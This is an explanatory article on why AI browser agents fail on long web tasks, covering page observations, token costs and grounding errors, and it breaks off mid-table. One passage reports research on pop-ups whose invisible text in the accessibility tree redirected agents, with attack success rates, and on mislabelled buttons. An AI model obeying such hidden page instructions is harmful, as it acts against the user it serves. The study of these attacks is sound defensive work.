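# Why AI browser agents fail on long tasks on live websites

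## What a browser agent is and how it takes a step

A browser agent is an AI model with software that lets it read web pages and act on them to complete a task. A person states the task in ordinary language, for example "find a hotel in Ghent for under 120 euros a night", and the agent opens pages, types into search boxes, clicks buttons and fills in forms until it finishes or gives up. The model is normally a large language model, a neural network that takes in text (and, in most recent systems, images) and produces text. Because the model can't operate a browser by itself, the software around it, called the harness, captures the current page, passes it to the model with a set of possible actions, and carries out the one the model picks.

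Programs operated websites long before language models did. An ordinary automation script names every button in advance and works only on the site it was written for. Other programs skip the visible page and exchange data with a site through an API, a channel that the site's owner provides for software. A browser agent needs neither a site-specific script nor an API. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that works from the pixels on the screen with a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it can use sites that offer no API. But because nobody has prepared the pages for it, the agent has to work out during the task which button it needs.

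### The loop

Li and Waldo (2024), in *WebSuite*, a test for diagnosing agents' errors, give a plain account of the usual procedure: the agent starts with a goal and a web address, reads the page, asks a language model for the next action, and repeats. In more detail:

1. The harness opens a starting page and receives the task from the user.
2. It records an observation, a representation of the page as it stands at that moment.
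3. It calls the model, sending the task, the observation and some record of what has happened so far.
4. The model writes a short passage of reasoning and then an action, such as a click on a particular button.
5. The harness turns that action into a browser event and executes it.
6. The site responds. A new page may load, a menu may open, an error message may appear, or nothing visible may happen. The harness records a new observation and calls the model again.

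A step is one round of observing the page, choosing an action and executing it. Some harnesses let the model choose a batch of actions in one call, which counts as a single step. A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions on one task. In 2026, Microsoft researchers described this step-by-step approach as the dominant paradigm for web agents.

The model keeps no memory between calls. If it needs information from step 3 at step 12, the harness must include that information in the input for step 12. The whole input must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text and images the model can take in at once.

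A run normally ends when the agent declares the task complete, though the agent may be wrong. In *WebSuite*'s early trials, agents had trouble reaching that point and clicked the same element dozens of times, so Li and Waldo imposed time limits. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) lists other endings: an execution error, too many repetitions of an action, or a preset maximum number of steps. OpenAI's agent also pauses when it needs the user, for instance to enter a password or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep programs out.

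### Observations and actions

A browser turns a page's code into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree that contains every heading, picture, menu and button. An "Add to basket" button sits inside a product panel, which sits inside the body of the page. The harness can give the model this tree as text. It can also use the accessibility tree, a reduced version made for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. The accessibility tree gives each element's role, name and state, such as a button named "Add to basket" that is currently disabled. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), who introduced a set of self-hosted test websites in *WebArena*, describe the accessibility tree as more compact than the DOM while keeping most of the page's structure. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, often only the part visible without scrolling. Zhou and colleagues let agents use any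 of these representations and also give them the page's address and the open tabs.

An agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as the twelve in WebArena. Some operate on the page (click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll, do nothing), and the rest open, close and switch tabs or move between URLs. An agent can identify an element by its screen coordinates or by a number the harness has assigned to it. If the observation contains the line "[1582] Add to Cart", the command "click [1582]" clicks that button.

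A complete action has up to three parts. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) represents them as a triplet (e, o, v), where e is the element, o is the operation, and v is a value if the operation needs one. When the agent enters a date, e is the date field, o is "type" and v is the date. The paper's agent, SeeAct, first described its intended action in words, and a separate procedure then had to find the matching element. Converting an intended action into the exact element or screen position is called grounding. An agent can correctly choose to press the search button and still press something else, so diagnosing a failure involves separating errors in choosing the action from errors in grounding it.

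### The formal picture

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions in which each action changes the situation and the decision-maker sees only part of it. At step t, the site is in a state sₜ, which covers much more than the visible page. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) count the databases on the site's servers and hidden elements of the DOM as part of the state. The agent cannot observe sₜ directly. It receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ, and the site moves to a new state sₜ₊₁.

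Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, write the choice of action as

aₜ ~ π( · | x, Hₜ), where Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Here x is the task and Hₜ is the history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far, including the current page. The policy π, which in a browser agent is the language model, assigns a probability to each possible action given the task and the history. The sign ~ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Two attempts at the same task can therefore involve different actions, so one success does not establish repeat reliability, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts.

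A browser agent conditions on its history as well as the current page because, according to Savadikar and colleagues, the page does not show which parts of the task are complete, which remain, or which actions have already failed. Wang and colleagues add that many actions only make sense in light of earlier ones, such as a query typed two pages ago. The agent therefore has to keep track of the goal, its constraints, what is done, what it has found and what remains. This information is called the task state, and it is not stored anywhere on the website.

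In practice, few agents work from the full history Hₜ, because web pages are long and a few dozen of them can overflow the context window. *TimeWarp* (2026) describes a common approximation that keeps only the latest observation and the model's earlier responses. Savadikar and colleagues describe the general case, in which the agent replaces the history with a compact record Cₜ and updates it at every step. Such an agent acts on incomplete information, because the observation leaves out part of the site and the record leaves out part of the earlier observations.

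Zhou and colleagues treat the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ as deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This is reasonable for test sites that researchers host themselves and can reset. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* instead treats the step as random, which better fits a live website (a real site on the public internet), where prices, stock and pop-ups change without any action by the agent.

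Success also depends on the hidden state. If the task is to place an order, WebArena's evaluation checks whether the order exists. On a live website, outsiders cannot inspect the shop's database, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task.

### An example: buying a Dutch oven

Suppose a user writes, "Find a 5.5-quart Dutch oven in light green, compare its price at two shops and put the cheaper one in the basket." A Dutch oven is a heavy cooking pot with a lid. This example adds the price comparison and the basket to a task in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) that asks whether the manufacturer Le Creuset offers this size in this colour. A person would need a few minutes. The table below lists the parts of the task, most of which take an agent several steps.

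| Stage | What the agent has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the first shop | Open the site, type the product into the search box, submit | A cookie notice covers the box; the text lands in a newsletter field |
| 2. Open the right product | Read or filter the results and follow a link | It opens a 4.5-quart pot, or a set that includes the right one |
| 3. Select size and colour | Choose 5.5 quarts and light green | The shop uses another name for the colour; the default colour stays selected |
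| 4. Note the price | Read the price and check that the pot is in stock | It takes the crossed-out old price, or the price of another colour |
| 5. Repeat at the second shop | Find the same pot on a site with a different layout | It finds a similar pot from another maker |
| 6. Compare | Set the two prices side by side | The first price is no longer in the model's input |
| 7. Add the cheaper pot | Return to that shop if necessary and press the button | The colour has reset; a second click adds a second pot |
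| 8. Check and stop | Open the basket, confirm the contents, report to the user | It stops without looking, or continues to checkout, which nobody asked for |

Li and Waldo saw errors much like some of these in experiments on a small test shop. In their 2024 test, SeeAct failed to open the correct search result in all 13 instances because it tried to click the box around the link instead of the link. An older agent, natbot, had no trouble with links but completed the shipping form in only one of eight attempts. In a separate exercise, natbot had to filter a list for orders from the USA, but it filtered the customers' names for "USA" instead of their countries. Both agents are obsolete, and their scores do not apply to current models. The results still show that two agents can fail at different points in the same errand. SeeAct failed at the equivalent of stage 2, and natbot usually failed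 at the kind of form that would follow stage 8 if the user wanted the pot delivered.

Suppose the first shop charges $380 and the second $345. While the second shop's page is open, the current observation contains the $345 price, but the $380 price is in the history. If the harness has dropped the earlier page and the model never wrote the price down, the agent must go back and look again, or guess. Stage 7 involves hidden state, which here includes the size and colour of the pot that the shop's server has recorded. After the click, a small counter at the top of the page may change from 0 to 1, but it doesn't show the size or colour, so the agent has to open the basket to check them.

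Stage 7 also makes this a state-changing task, one that alters something on the site's side. The change is mild, since an unwanted pot is easy to remove from a basket, while an unwanted order would be much more trouble to undo.

### From World of Bits to late 2026

Current research on browser agents goes back to *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a platform on which agents completed web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its best-known tasks were small and artificial, such as clicking a particular link or dragging numbers into order. Two collections from 2023 came closer to ordinary web use. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with the pages saved for offline testing. The pages average 1,135 elements and the tasks 7.3 actions. The best models got about half of the individual steps right but no more than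 about 7% of whole tasks, under a strict rule that failed a task for any departure from the human demonstration. In *WebArena*, any route to the right result counted as a success. Its 812 tasks ran on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code repository and similar sites. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4, still completed only 14.41% of them, compared with 78.24% for people.

Browser agents improved once models could read images. In 2024 Zheng and colleagues tested SeeAct on live websites with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts screenshots. It completed 51.1% of tasks when people located the page elements it described, against 13.3% for an agent using text-only GPT-4, so planning had improved well ahead of grounding, the step of locating those elements. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which worked from screenshots in its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*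 (2025), it handed control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Its underlying model scored 58.1% on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on popular live sites that OpenAI called mostly "relatively simple". Results were more uneven in a handful of trials on everyday tasks. Operator created a shopping list in all ten attempts but found a house that met several requirements in only three of ten. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

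By late 2026 the best models can do most short tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model, from March 2026, succeeded on 92.8% of Online-Mind2Web, a set of mostly short tasks on live websites. Pointing has also become accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests locating items on a screen. Long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps and often several sites, are harder, as are tasks that submit something. In April 2026 GPT-5.4 fully completed 33.5% of the long tasks in Odysseys, and the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 44.5%. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on purchases, bookings and applications on live sites, and the best model finished a third of them. Newer models have since replaced these. One of them, Opus 5, leads Snorkel AI's ranking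 for OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer workflows, with 44.33% fully completed. Those workflows are not confined to the web, so the figure is only indirect evidence about browser agents, but it gives little reason to think that long tasks have become easy.

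## How a web page is turned into something a model can read

At each step, the model can act only on what the observation contains, so it can't choose a button that the harness left out of the text. But ordinary pages are long and every step needs a new observation, so the harness has to leave some content out before the model has chosen an action.

### From page code to model input

A website sends the browser HTML, a text format in which tags mark headings, links, form fields and other parts of a page. The browser builds the DOM from this HTML, and scripts then add, change and remove elements. To produce a raw HTML observation, the harness writes the current DOM back out as text, with an identifier for each element. The model's software splits this text into tokens, which are short pieces, often parts of words. Context windows are measured in tokens, and model use is priced by the token.

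*TimeWarp* shows one page, an early Wikipedia home page, in several formats. One of its links appears as `<a bid="7" href="/" visible="">HomePage</a>` in HTML and as `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable, visible` in the accessibility tree, with 7 as the identifier in both. The two lines are about equally long, so the tree is shorter mostly because it leaves out other content, such as the metadata at the top of the file.

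A pruned DOM is HTML with parts removed. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, give the code of one pruning program, which works roughly as follows:

1. It deletes the page's metadata, scripts and style sheets.
2. It keeps every control, such as a button, link, menu or input field.
3. It keeps any other element that shares a word with the task or with the agent's earlier actions.
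4. It keeps the ancestors of those elements, so that the result is still a tree.
5. It deletes the other elements and strips all attributes that are not on a fixed list.

The browser builds the accessibility tree. It takes each element's role from the HTML tag or from ARIA attributes, which are labels that developers add for screen readers, and its name from the visible text or a label. The harness then prints one line per element. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

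Harnesses differ in how much of the tree they print. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows a rich and a simple version for the same shop administration page. The rich version marks the button "All Store Views" as one that opens a menu. The simple version gives only the button and its label, so the model has to click it to discover the menu. According to the paper, the rich version is much longer and therefore harder to train a model on.

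When the harness sends a screenshot, the model's image component divides it into patches and converts them into numerical representations. These take up room in the context window, as text does. Many harnesses send a screenshot and a tree together.

### What 50 steps cost

An average Mind2Web page has 1,135 elements, but its token count determines the cost. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, a page of raw HTML runs from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured the average input per step on these tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The table multiplies those averages by 50 to estimate the total input for a 50-step task.

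| Input | Tokens per step | 50 steps, current page only | 50 steps, all earlier pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 56,653 | 2.83 million | 72.2 million |
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 | 336,000 | 8.57 million |
| Tree and screenshot | 7,446 | 372,300 | 9.49 million |

The last column is much larger because each call includes every page so far, so fifty calls contain 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 pages. With HTML, the agent would not reach the fiftieth call, because a context window of one million tokens would overflow at the eighteenth page. The totals are extrapolated from tasks on one business platform that ended after at most 15 steps.

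*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) priced input tokens at $2 per million. At that price, 50 steps with only the current page cost about $5.70 in HTML and $0.67 with the tree. In May 2026 tests by Enomoto and colleagues, an agent using the open model Qwen3.5-122B took 65.7 seconds per step with full HTML, or about 55 minutes for 50 steps. A pruned DOM cut this to 30.2 seconds per step.

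Page sizes vary widely between sites. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted only 2,210 tokens per step for a standard text agent on WebArena's self-hosted sites, though with an older tokenizer. Kerboua and colleagues say accessibility trees are about ten times smaller than the DOM but often still exceed tens of thousands of tokens.

### Where the conversion breaks

Web pages wrap their controls in many nested containers, most of which exist only for layout. These containers make the HTML long, but they also show which elements belong together. For example, a price and an "Add to basket" button in the same container belong to the same product. Some agents discard this grouping. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (Ianta and Stroulia, 2026) describes one, WILBUR, that reduces the page to a list of its innermost elements. On a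 results page, such a list may contain twenty identical buttons with little to connect each one to its product. Keeping the tree of elements does not fully solve the problem, because its hierarchy often fails to match the visual layout (*A11y-Compressor*, 2026). Two items side by side on the screen can be far apart in the tree.

Unlabelled elements are another problem. If a shop uses a picture of a basket as a link and provides no text for it, the browser has no name to put in the tree. The rich tree in *Thinking vs. Doing* includes such a link with an empty name, and the simple tree omits it. According to *Building Browser Agents*, many commercial sites don't meet accessibility guidelines because their developers did not put in the extra work. If a developer builds a "button" from a generic box and a script, the tree may show some text but no button.

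A harness can miss content inside an iframe, which is a separate document embedded in a page. If the harness writes out only the outer document, it gets an empty container. Ianta and Stroulia ran into this problem on Canvas, a learning platform whose text editor sits in an iframe. XPaths, which locate an element by its position in the tree, can't reach the editor from the outer page, so their agent, OdoBot, stores the editor's own identifier and operates the editor through JavaScript. Content can also be missed when a component, such as a date picker, uses shadow DOM to keep its elements in a separate tree attached to the main one. The usual way of writing out a page's HTML skips that tree, but the browser's accessibility tree normally includes it.

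Some web pages draw maps, charts or spreadsheets on a canvas, a single element on which a script paints pixels. The DOM contains the canvas but none of the words or shapes painted on it, though a screenshot captures them. *Region4Web* (2026), a method for grouping accessibility-tree elements into regions, lists canvas pages among those it handles less well.

When a list loads more results as the user scrolls, the DOM contains only the results loaded so far, and some sites also remove rows that have moved out of view. Yang and colleagues removed their agent's scroll action and sent it the full page, because agents tended to scroll aimlessly when they couldn't see a useful link. This helped on WebArena, but on a shop that loads twenty products at a time, the same agent would see only the first twenty.

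Identifiers can also change when a page is reloaded. When Enomoto and colleagues replayed recorded actions in a new browser session, the DOM differed from the original because of timestamps and elements whose presence depended on loading times. They had to clean both versions and renumber their elements before matching them. An agent that reads new identifiers at every step avoids most of this problem, but one that reuses an identifier from before a reload may act on the wrong element.

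Finally, the label in the tree can contradict the one on the screen. An ARIA label normally replaces an element's visible text in the accessibility tree, so a button that shows "Decline" to a person can appear as "Accept" to an agent that reads only the tree. This may be deliberate, or a developer may have changed the visible text and forgotten the label. Kerboua and colleagues tested pop-ups whose text was invisible to people but present in the tree, and which directed the agent to another web address. On 114 forum tasks, GPT-4.1 fell for 90.4% of these attacks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 81.6%, though both models have since been replaced. Wrong labels may be less effective than these hidden instructions, but both depend on text that a person looking at the page would not see.

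### Ranking the elements

One way to shrink a page is to score its elements for relevance and keep the best. Deng and colleagues did this for Mind2Web. They first used simple rules to remove invisible and uninformative elements, which cut the average page by about half, to 580 elements. In the training data, this kept the correct element 94.7% of the time. A small language model then scored the remaining elements against the task and the previous actions, and passed on the top 50. A large model chose among these in groups of five, with the option of rejecting all five, until one element was left.

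The correct element was among the top 50 in 85.3% to 88.9% of cases, depending on whether the ranking model had trained on similar tasks and sites. This share, called recall, is the upper limit on the large model's accuracy at each step, because the model can't choose an element it never receives. If recall is 88.9% and misses are independent, the correct element would be available at every step in about 44% of seven-step tasks (0.889⁷) and 0.3% of 50-step tasks (0.889⁵⁰). Real misses probably cluster on difficult pages, and an agent on a live website can sometimes take another route, so the true loss should be smaller. Even so, this level of recall looks inadequate for long tasks.

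*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) found that Mind2Web's ranking stage significantly lowered an agent's performance, while *From Grounding to Planning* (2024) found that shorter lists of candidate elements consistently improved performance. Both results could be true if a short list helps whenever it includes the correct element, but a poor ranker often leaves that element out.

Enomoto and colleagues looked for the parts of a page that an agent needs. They took successful runs, deleted the items that the model had reported as relevant at one step, and let the agent continue. When the task failed twice, they reduced the deleted items to a minimal set whose removal still made the agent go wrong. Of the 59 minimal sets from WorkArena, 80% contained a single item, such as one attribute or one piece of text. Success can therefore depend on a very small part of a page that runs to tens of thousands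 of tokens.

One of their cases shows how ranking loses such an item. The task was to create a user account, and one step required setting the date format to "dd/MM/yyyy", which shares no words with the task description. A keyword search missed the date format even when it kept 500 elements, and a search by similarity of meaning found it only when it kept at least 100.

Kerboua and colleagues used a cheaper language model to select which parts of the page to keep. It read the task and the numbered lines of the accessibility tree, and was instructed to keep any line that might be relevant. With the full tree, the main model, GPT-4.1, completed 53.6% of 330 WorkArena tasks. When GPT-5-mini removed 61% of the tree, GPT-4.1 still completed 53.2%, and the total cost fell from $55.60 to $38.10. Keyword and similarity searches removed slightly less of the tree, 54% to 56%, but GPT-4.1 then completed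 only 42.4% to 45.8% of the tasks. Kerboua and colleagues attribute the difference to parts of the page that the task never mentions but that the model needs to understand its situation.

The instruction to keep doubtful lines raised success on WebArena's forum tasks to 52.6%, from 39.5% with a neutral instruction. Despite its low price, the method can be slow. When Enomoto and colleagues adapted it to full HTML and used a much larger model as the selector, selection took about three minutes per step, which made the agent slower than one that read everything.

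Selection can also hide an obstacle from the model without removing it from the page. In the pop-up experiment, a version of FocusAgent with an added warning about attacks reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 90.4% to 1.0%. But it completed only 2.0% of the tasks under attack, compared with 51.8% without an attack. The selector had discarded the pop-up along with its close button, which also contained the malicious text. The pop-up stayed open and blocked the page, but the main model had no information about it.

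### Distilling the page

Distillation shortens a page by general rules about types of content, without scoring each element. *Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses among three views of the DOM. The first contains only text and suits reading tasks, the second contains buttons, links and input fields, and the third, which is the longest, covers the whole page. The last two preserve the relation between parent and child elements where possible. If the agent picks the text view when it needs a button, it has to request another view. All three views omit what pictures show, and in one failure message quoted in the paper, the agent reports that it could not describe a picture.

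AgentOccam rewrites the accessibility tree. It merges a link and a piece of plain text into one line when they have the same label, and it converts tables into Markdown, a plain-text format that doesn't need a separate label for every cell. On WebArena's shopping tasks, these changes cut the average observation from 3,148 tokens to 1,723. On the forum tasks, the average rose from 2,604 to 3,332, perhaps because the agent visited different pages. The simplification improved results on every kind of site except GitLab, a code repository, where the agent sometimes overlooked a simpler solution. With GPT-4 Turbo, the finished agent completed 43.1% of WebArena, compared with 16.5% for the standard agent. It also had a different list of actions and a planning method, so the shorter observations explain only part of the gain.

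Fixed rules fail when a site uses an unimportant-looking detail to convey something important. Automated optimization for WorkArena produced the five-stage pruning program described above. Qwen3.5-122B completed 40.9% of 33 tasks with this program and 48.5% with full HTML, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance. In one failed task, the agent had to choose a field in a list filter. The program kept all the relevant menus but removed the `class` attribute, which web designers use mainly for styling. The class names on a neighbouring menu had apparently shown which menu to use, and without them the agent clicked the wrong control.

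A harness can prune more safely if it has information about how the site's pages are organized. OdoBot learns from recorded demonstrations which regions of an application's pages contain related elements, and sends the model only the region needed for the next action. On 45 Canvas tasks, Ianta and Stroulia report that OdoBot used 44% fewer tokens than Agent-E and 80% fewer than WebVoyager, an agent that uses screenshots. This reduction depends on having demonstrations for the application, which a browser agent on an unfamiliar site does not have.

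### Observing only when something changes

All these methods process the whole page again at every step, even if nothing has changed. Sending only the changes is a simple alternative. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto and colleagues added the previous nine observations to the input. The average input was 39,011 tokens when they included these observations in full, and 13,670 when they listed only the differences between successive pages. GPT-5.1 completed 58.8% of tasks either way. Agent-E also reports changes after each action, for example that a click has opened a pop-up containing certain elements.

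Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, propose to go further and stop reading the page at every step. Their design uses two model calls with different jobs. One reads the full page and returns a short list of the elements relevant to the task, with their current values and the information needed to operate them. The other never receives the page itself. It works from the task, these short lists and a record of past actions, and it plans several actions at once. After each action, an ordinary program checks for four signals:

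- the web address has changed;
- a new interactive element, such as a menu or dialog, has appeared;
- the action has failed;
- the page has changed for a reason unrelated to the agent, as when a cookie notice appears.

If there is no signal, the harness carries out the next planned action without calling a model. If there is one, the first model reads the page again and the second revises its plan. Gaur and Lane illustrate this with a hypothetical purchase of headphones that takes 12 actions and six readings of the page. They ran no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the design makes agents more successful or saves money.

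The paper describes how the method could fail. A price may change or an error message may appear inside an existing element without triggering a signal, and the agent would continue with outdated information. Choosing "Software" in a menu when the task requires "Hardware" also triggers no signal, because the action itself succeeds. The model that reads the page also has to predict what the planning model will need, a problem that ranking shares.

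The argument for the design depends on the claim that irrelevant page content harms a model's reasoning even when it fits in the context window. The evidence is mixed, because some models do better with longer input.

### Text, images or both

*Read More, Think More* contains the broadest recent comparison, covering 330 WorkArena tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed.

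| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | not applicable |

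The stronger models did better with HTML than with the tree, even though the HTML was more than eight times as long, and GPT-5.1 gained more from HTML when it had more room to reason. Most of the weaker models did worse with HTML. The errors suggest why. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named elements that did not exist much more often. The stronger models made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element, possibly because this HTML included layout information about which elements lie on top. Enomoto and colleagues did not test that explanation by removing the information.

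The gain from HTML was also uneven across tasks. For GPT-5.1 with high effort, it came almost entirely from filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts, while results on filling in forms became slightly worse. HTML may therefore not help with state-changing tasks, which usually involve forms. All the tasks ran on one platform and ended within 15 steps, and the HTML runs included no earlier pages, so the comparison doesn't show whether full HTML still helps at step 40, when the cost is highest and the model has much more to keep track of.

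Adding a screenshot to the tree made less difference, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 1.2 points and GPT-5.1's by 3.9 or 6.7, depending on reasoning effort. Kerboua and colleagues report a sampling error of about 2.7 points for a single score on this benchmark. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a smaller test on a calendar site, where Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 tasks with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot, a difference well within chance. Both studies used sites whose trees gave the agents a usable description of the page, but a screenshot should help more on a page with a canvas or unlabelled icons.

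Neither study tried screenshots alone. Ianta and Stroulia collect 2024 scores on the WebVoyager tasks that show how hard it is to separate the effect of the input from the effect of the rest of the agent. The WebVoyager agent completed 59.1% of the tasks with screenshots and 44.3% with text. Agent-E, which also used text and a model from the GPT-4 family, completed 73.1%. The gap between the two text-only agents was about twice the gap between screenshots and text in the WebVoyager agent.

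## Finding and operating the right element

An agent that has read a page and decided to press "Add to basket" still has to indicate that button in a form the harness can use, and the harness has to operate it. Three kinds of error are easy to confuse here:

- The agent chooses the wrong element, such as the link to a 4.5-quart Dutch oven when the user wants the 5.5-quart one.
- The agent chooses correctly but misses, so the click lands beside the button or on its neighbour.
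- The agent misreads the page, for example by taking a crossed-out price for the current one. Every click can then be accurate and the result still wrong.

These errors have different remedies. A better planner may prevent a wrong choice, but it won't correct a click that lands in the wrong place. The outcome alone rarely shows which error occurred, but the trajectory often does, because most agents write down what they intend to do before they act. If the agent writes that it will open the 5.5-quart pot and then clicks on an empty margin, it chose correctly but missed. An agent has misread the screenshot if it writes that a pot costs $345 when the price shown is $354.

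### Four ways to point at an element

When the observation is text, the model usually picks an element by giving the number the harness assigned to it, so it doesn't have to aim at a point on the screen. It can still fail if several "Add to basket" lines look the same, if pruning has removed the right line from the list, or if the model gives a number that isn't there.

In set-of-mark prompting, the harness draws a box around each operable element on the screenshot and prints a numbered label beside it, and the model replies with a label. The model can now see which product each button belongs to, but it has to match boxes with labels on a crowded image. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V described the right action but then gave the wrong label. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label, and the model invented a label instead of answering that none applied. In the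 other 46%, the model found the right box but gave another box's label.

Marks also depend on the program that decides what to mark. *WebSP-Eval* (Viswanathan Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on privacy and security settings, had to extend the WebVoyager agent's marking program to cover pop-ups and elements in the shadow DOM. It also gave the boxes random colours, because they were hard to see on some sites' dark backgrounds.

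With text matching, the model describes the element, such as a button with the text "Find Your Truck", and a program searches the DOM for elements of that type with that text. If several elements match, the model chooses among them. The method fails on icons without text and on controls whose label is in a separate element next to them.

A model that works from plain screenshots can instead predict coordinates, such as x = 379 and y = 528, and the harness clicks that position. This needs no list and no DOM, so it also works on a canvas. However, the click goes to whatever is at that position, even if the intended element is a few pixels away. The coordinates are also correct for only one image size, which caused one of the most damaging harness errors described below.

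### SeeAct: the same plan with different grounding

Zheng and colleagues compared several of these methods in early 2024. In their agent, SeeAct, GPT-4V described each action, and they varied only the method used to find the element it described. The table shows the percentage of steps on recorded Mind2Web pages where the agent chose both the right element and the right operation. Each column covers 30 tasks.

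| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Marks on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Choice from a text list | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| A person finds the described element | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

For the text list, GPT-4V chose among the top 50 elements from the same kind of ranking that Deng and colleagues used for Mind2Web. With marks on the same 50 elements, it got only about half as many steps right as with the list. More than a third of steps failed even when a person did the grounding, because GPT-4V had described a wrong action or one that differed from the recorded demonstration.

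On live websites, SeeAct completed 46 of 90 tasks (51.1%) when a person located the elements the model described, and 34 (37.8%) when it used the text list. Better grounding would therefore have saved about 12 tasks, but 44 failed even with human grounding. The gap between the two methods was wider on tasks that needed more actions, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to grounding errors that affected later steps.

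Predicting coordinates worked poorly at the time. CogAgent, an open model trained to point at screen positions, got only 13% to 18% of the Mind2Web steps right. It was a different model from GPT-4V, so its low score may not be due to the method alone.

### How pointing improved

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests pointing separately from planning. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. The screenshots cover three operating systems and 23 desktop applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. People with at least five years' experience of the software drew a tight box around the clickable area, and at least two annotators reviewed each example.

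The model receives the instruction and the screenshot and returns a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target's box. If the model returns a box instead, the test uses the centre of that box. The score is the percentage of correct points. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, an earlier test. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, 0.07% is the area of a square about 38 pixels wide.

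In January 2025 the best existing model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. Li and colleagues raised this to 48.1% without further training by searching the screen in stages. GPT-4o suggested where the target was likely to be, for example near "delete" for a "new" button. The software then cropped the screenshot to the most promising area, and OS-Atlas looked for the target there. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have been in finding a very small object in a very large image, more than in understanding the instruction.

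By September 2026 models no longer needed this help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3%. Astra missed about 115 targets and Sol about 365. Buttons on ordinary websites are mostly larger than the toolbar icons of a design program, so the miss rate on the web is probably lower. But the test uses still images and specifies the target. On a website the agent also has to choose the element, and the element has to respond.

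Clicking errors still occur in longer tasks, but they do not seem to be the main problem. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals within some 300 computer tasks. Even the top performers left many goals unmet; Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 75.7%. Dong lists mistaken clicks among the critical failure modes, along with actions irrelevant to the current goal. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Among the genuine failures, faults in planning and in checking results outnumbered errors in grounding and execution.

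### Between the model and the page

A click can go wrong even when the model points accurately, because the harness has to carry it out. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, where agents look up facts on live websites through the sites' own menus and filters. The agent works from screenshots and predicted coordinates. Over four official submissions between 29 August and 2 September 2026, its score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. All four used Claude Opus 4.6, and only the harness changed.

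Han divides each step into four stages and asks of every failure at which stage it happened.

| Stage | What has to happen | A failure in Han's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The harness turns the model's reply into the intended action | It typed stray formatting codes from the reply into search boxes |
| Execution | The action takes effect on the page | Every click landed at three-quarters of its intended coordinates |
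| Feedback | The harness tells the model how the page reacted | It reported that a successful click had changed nothing |
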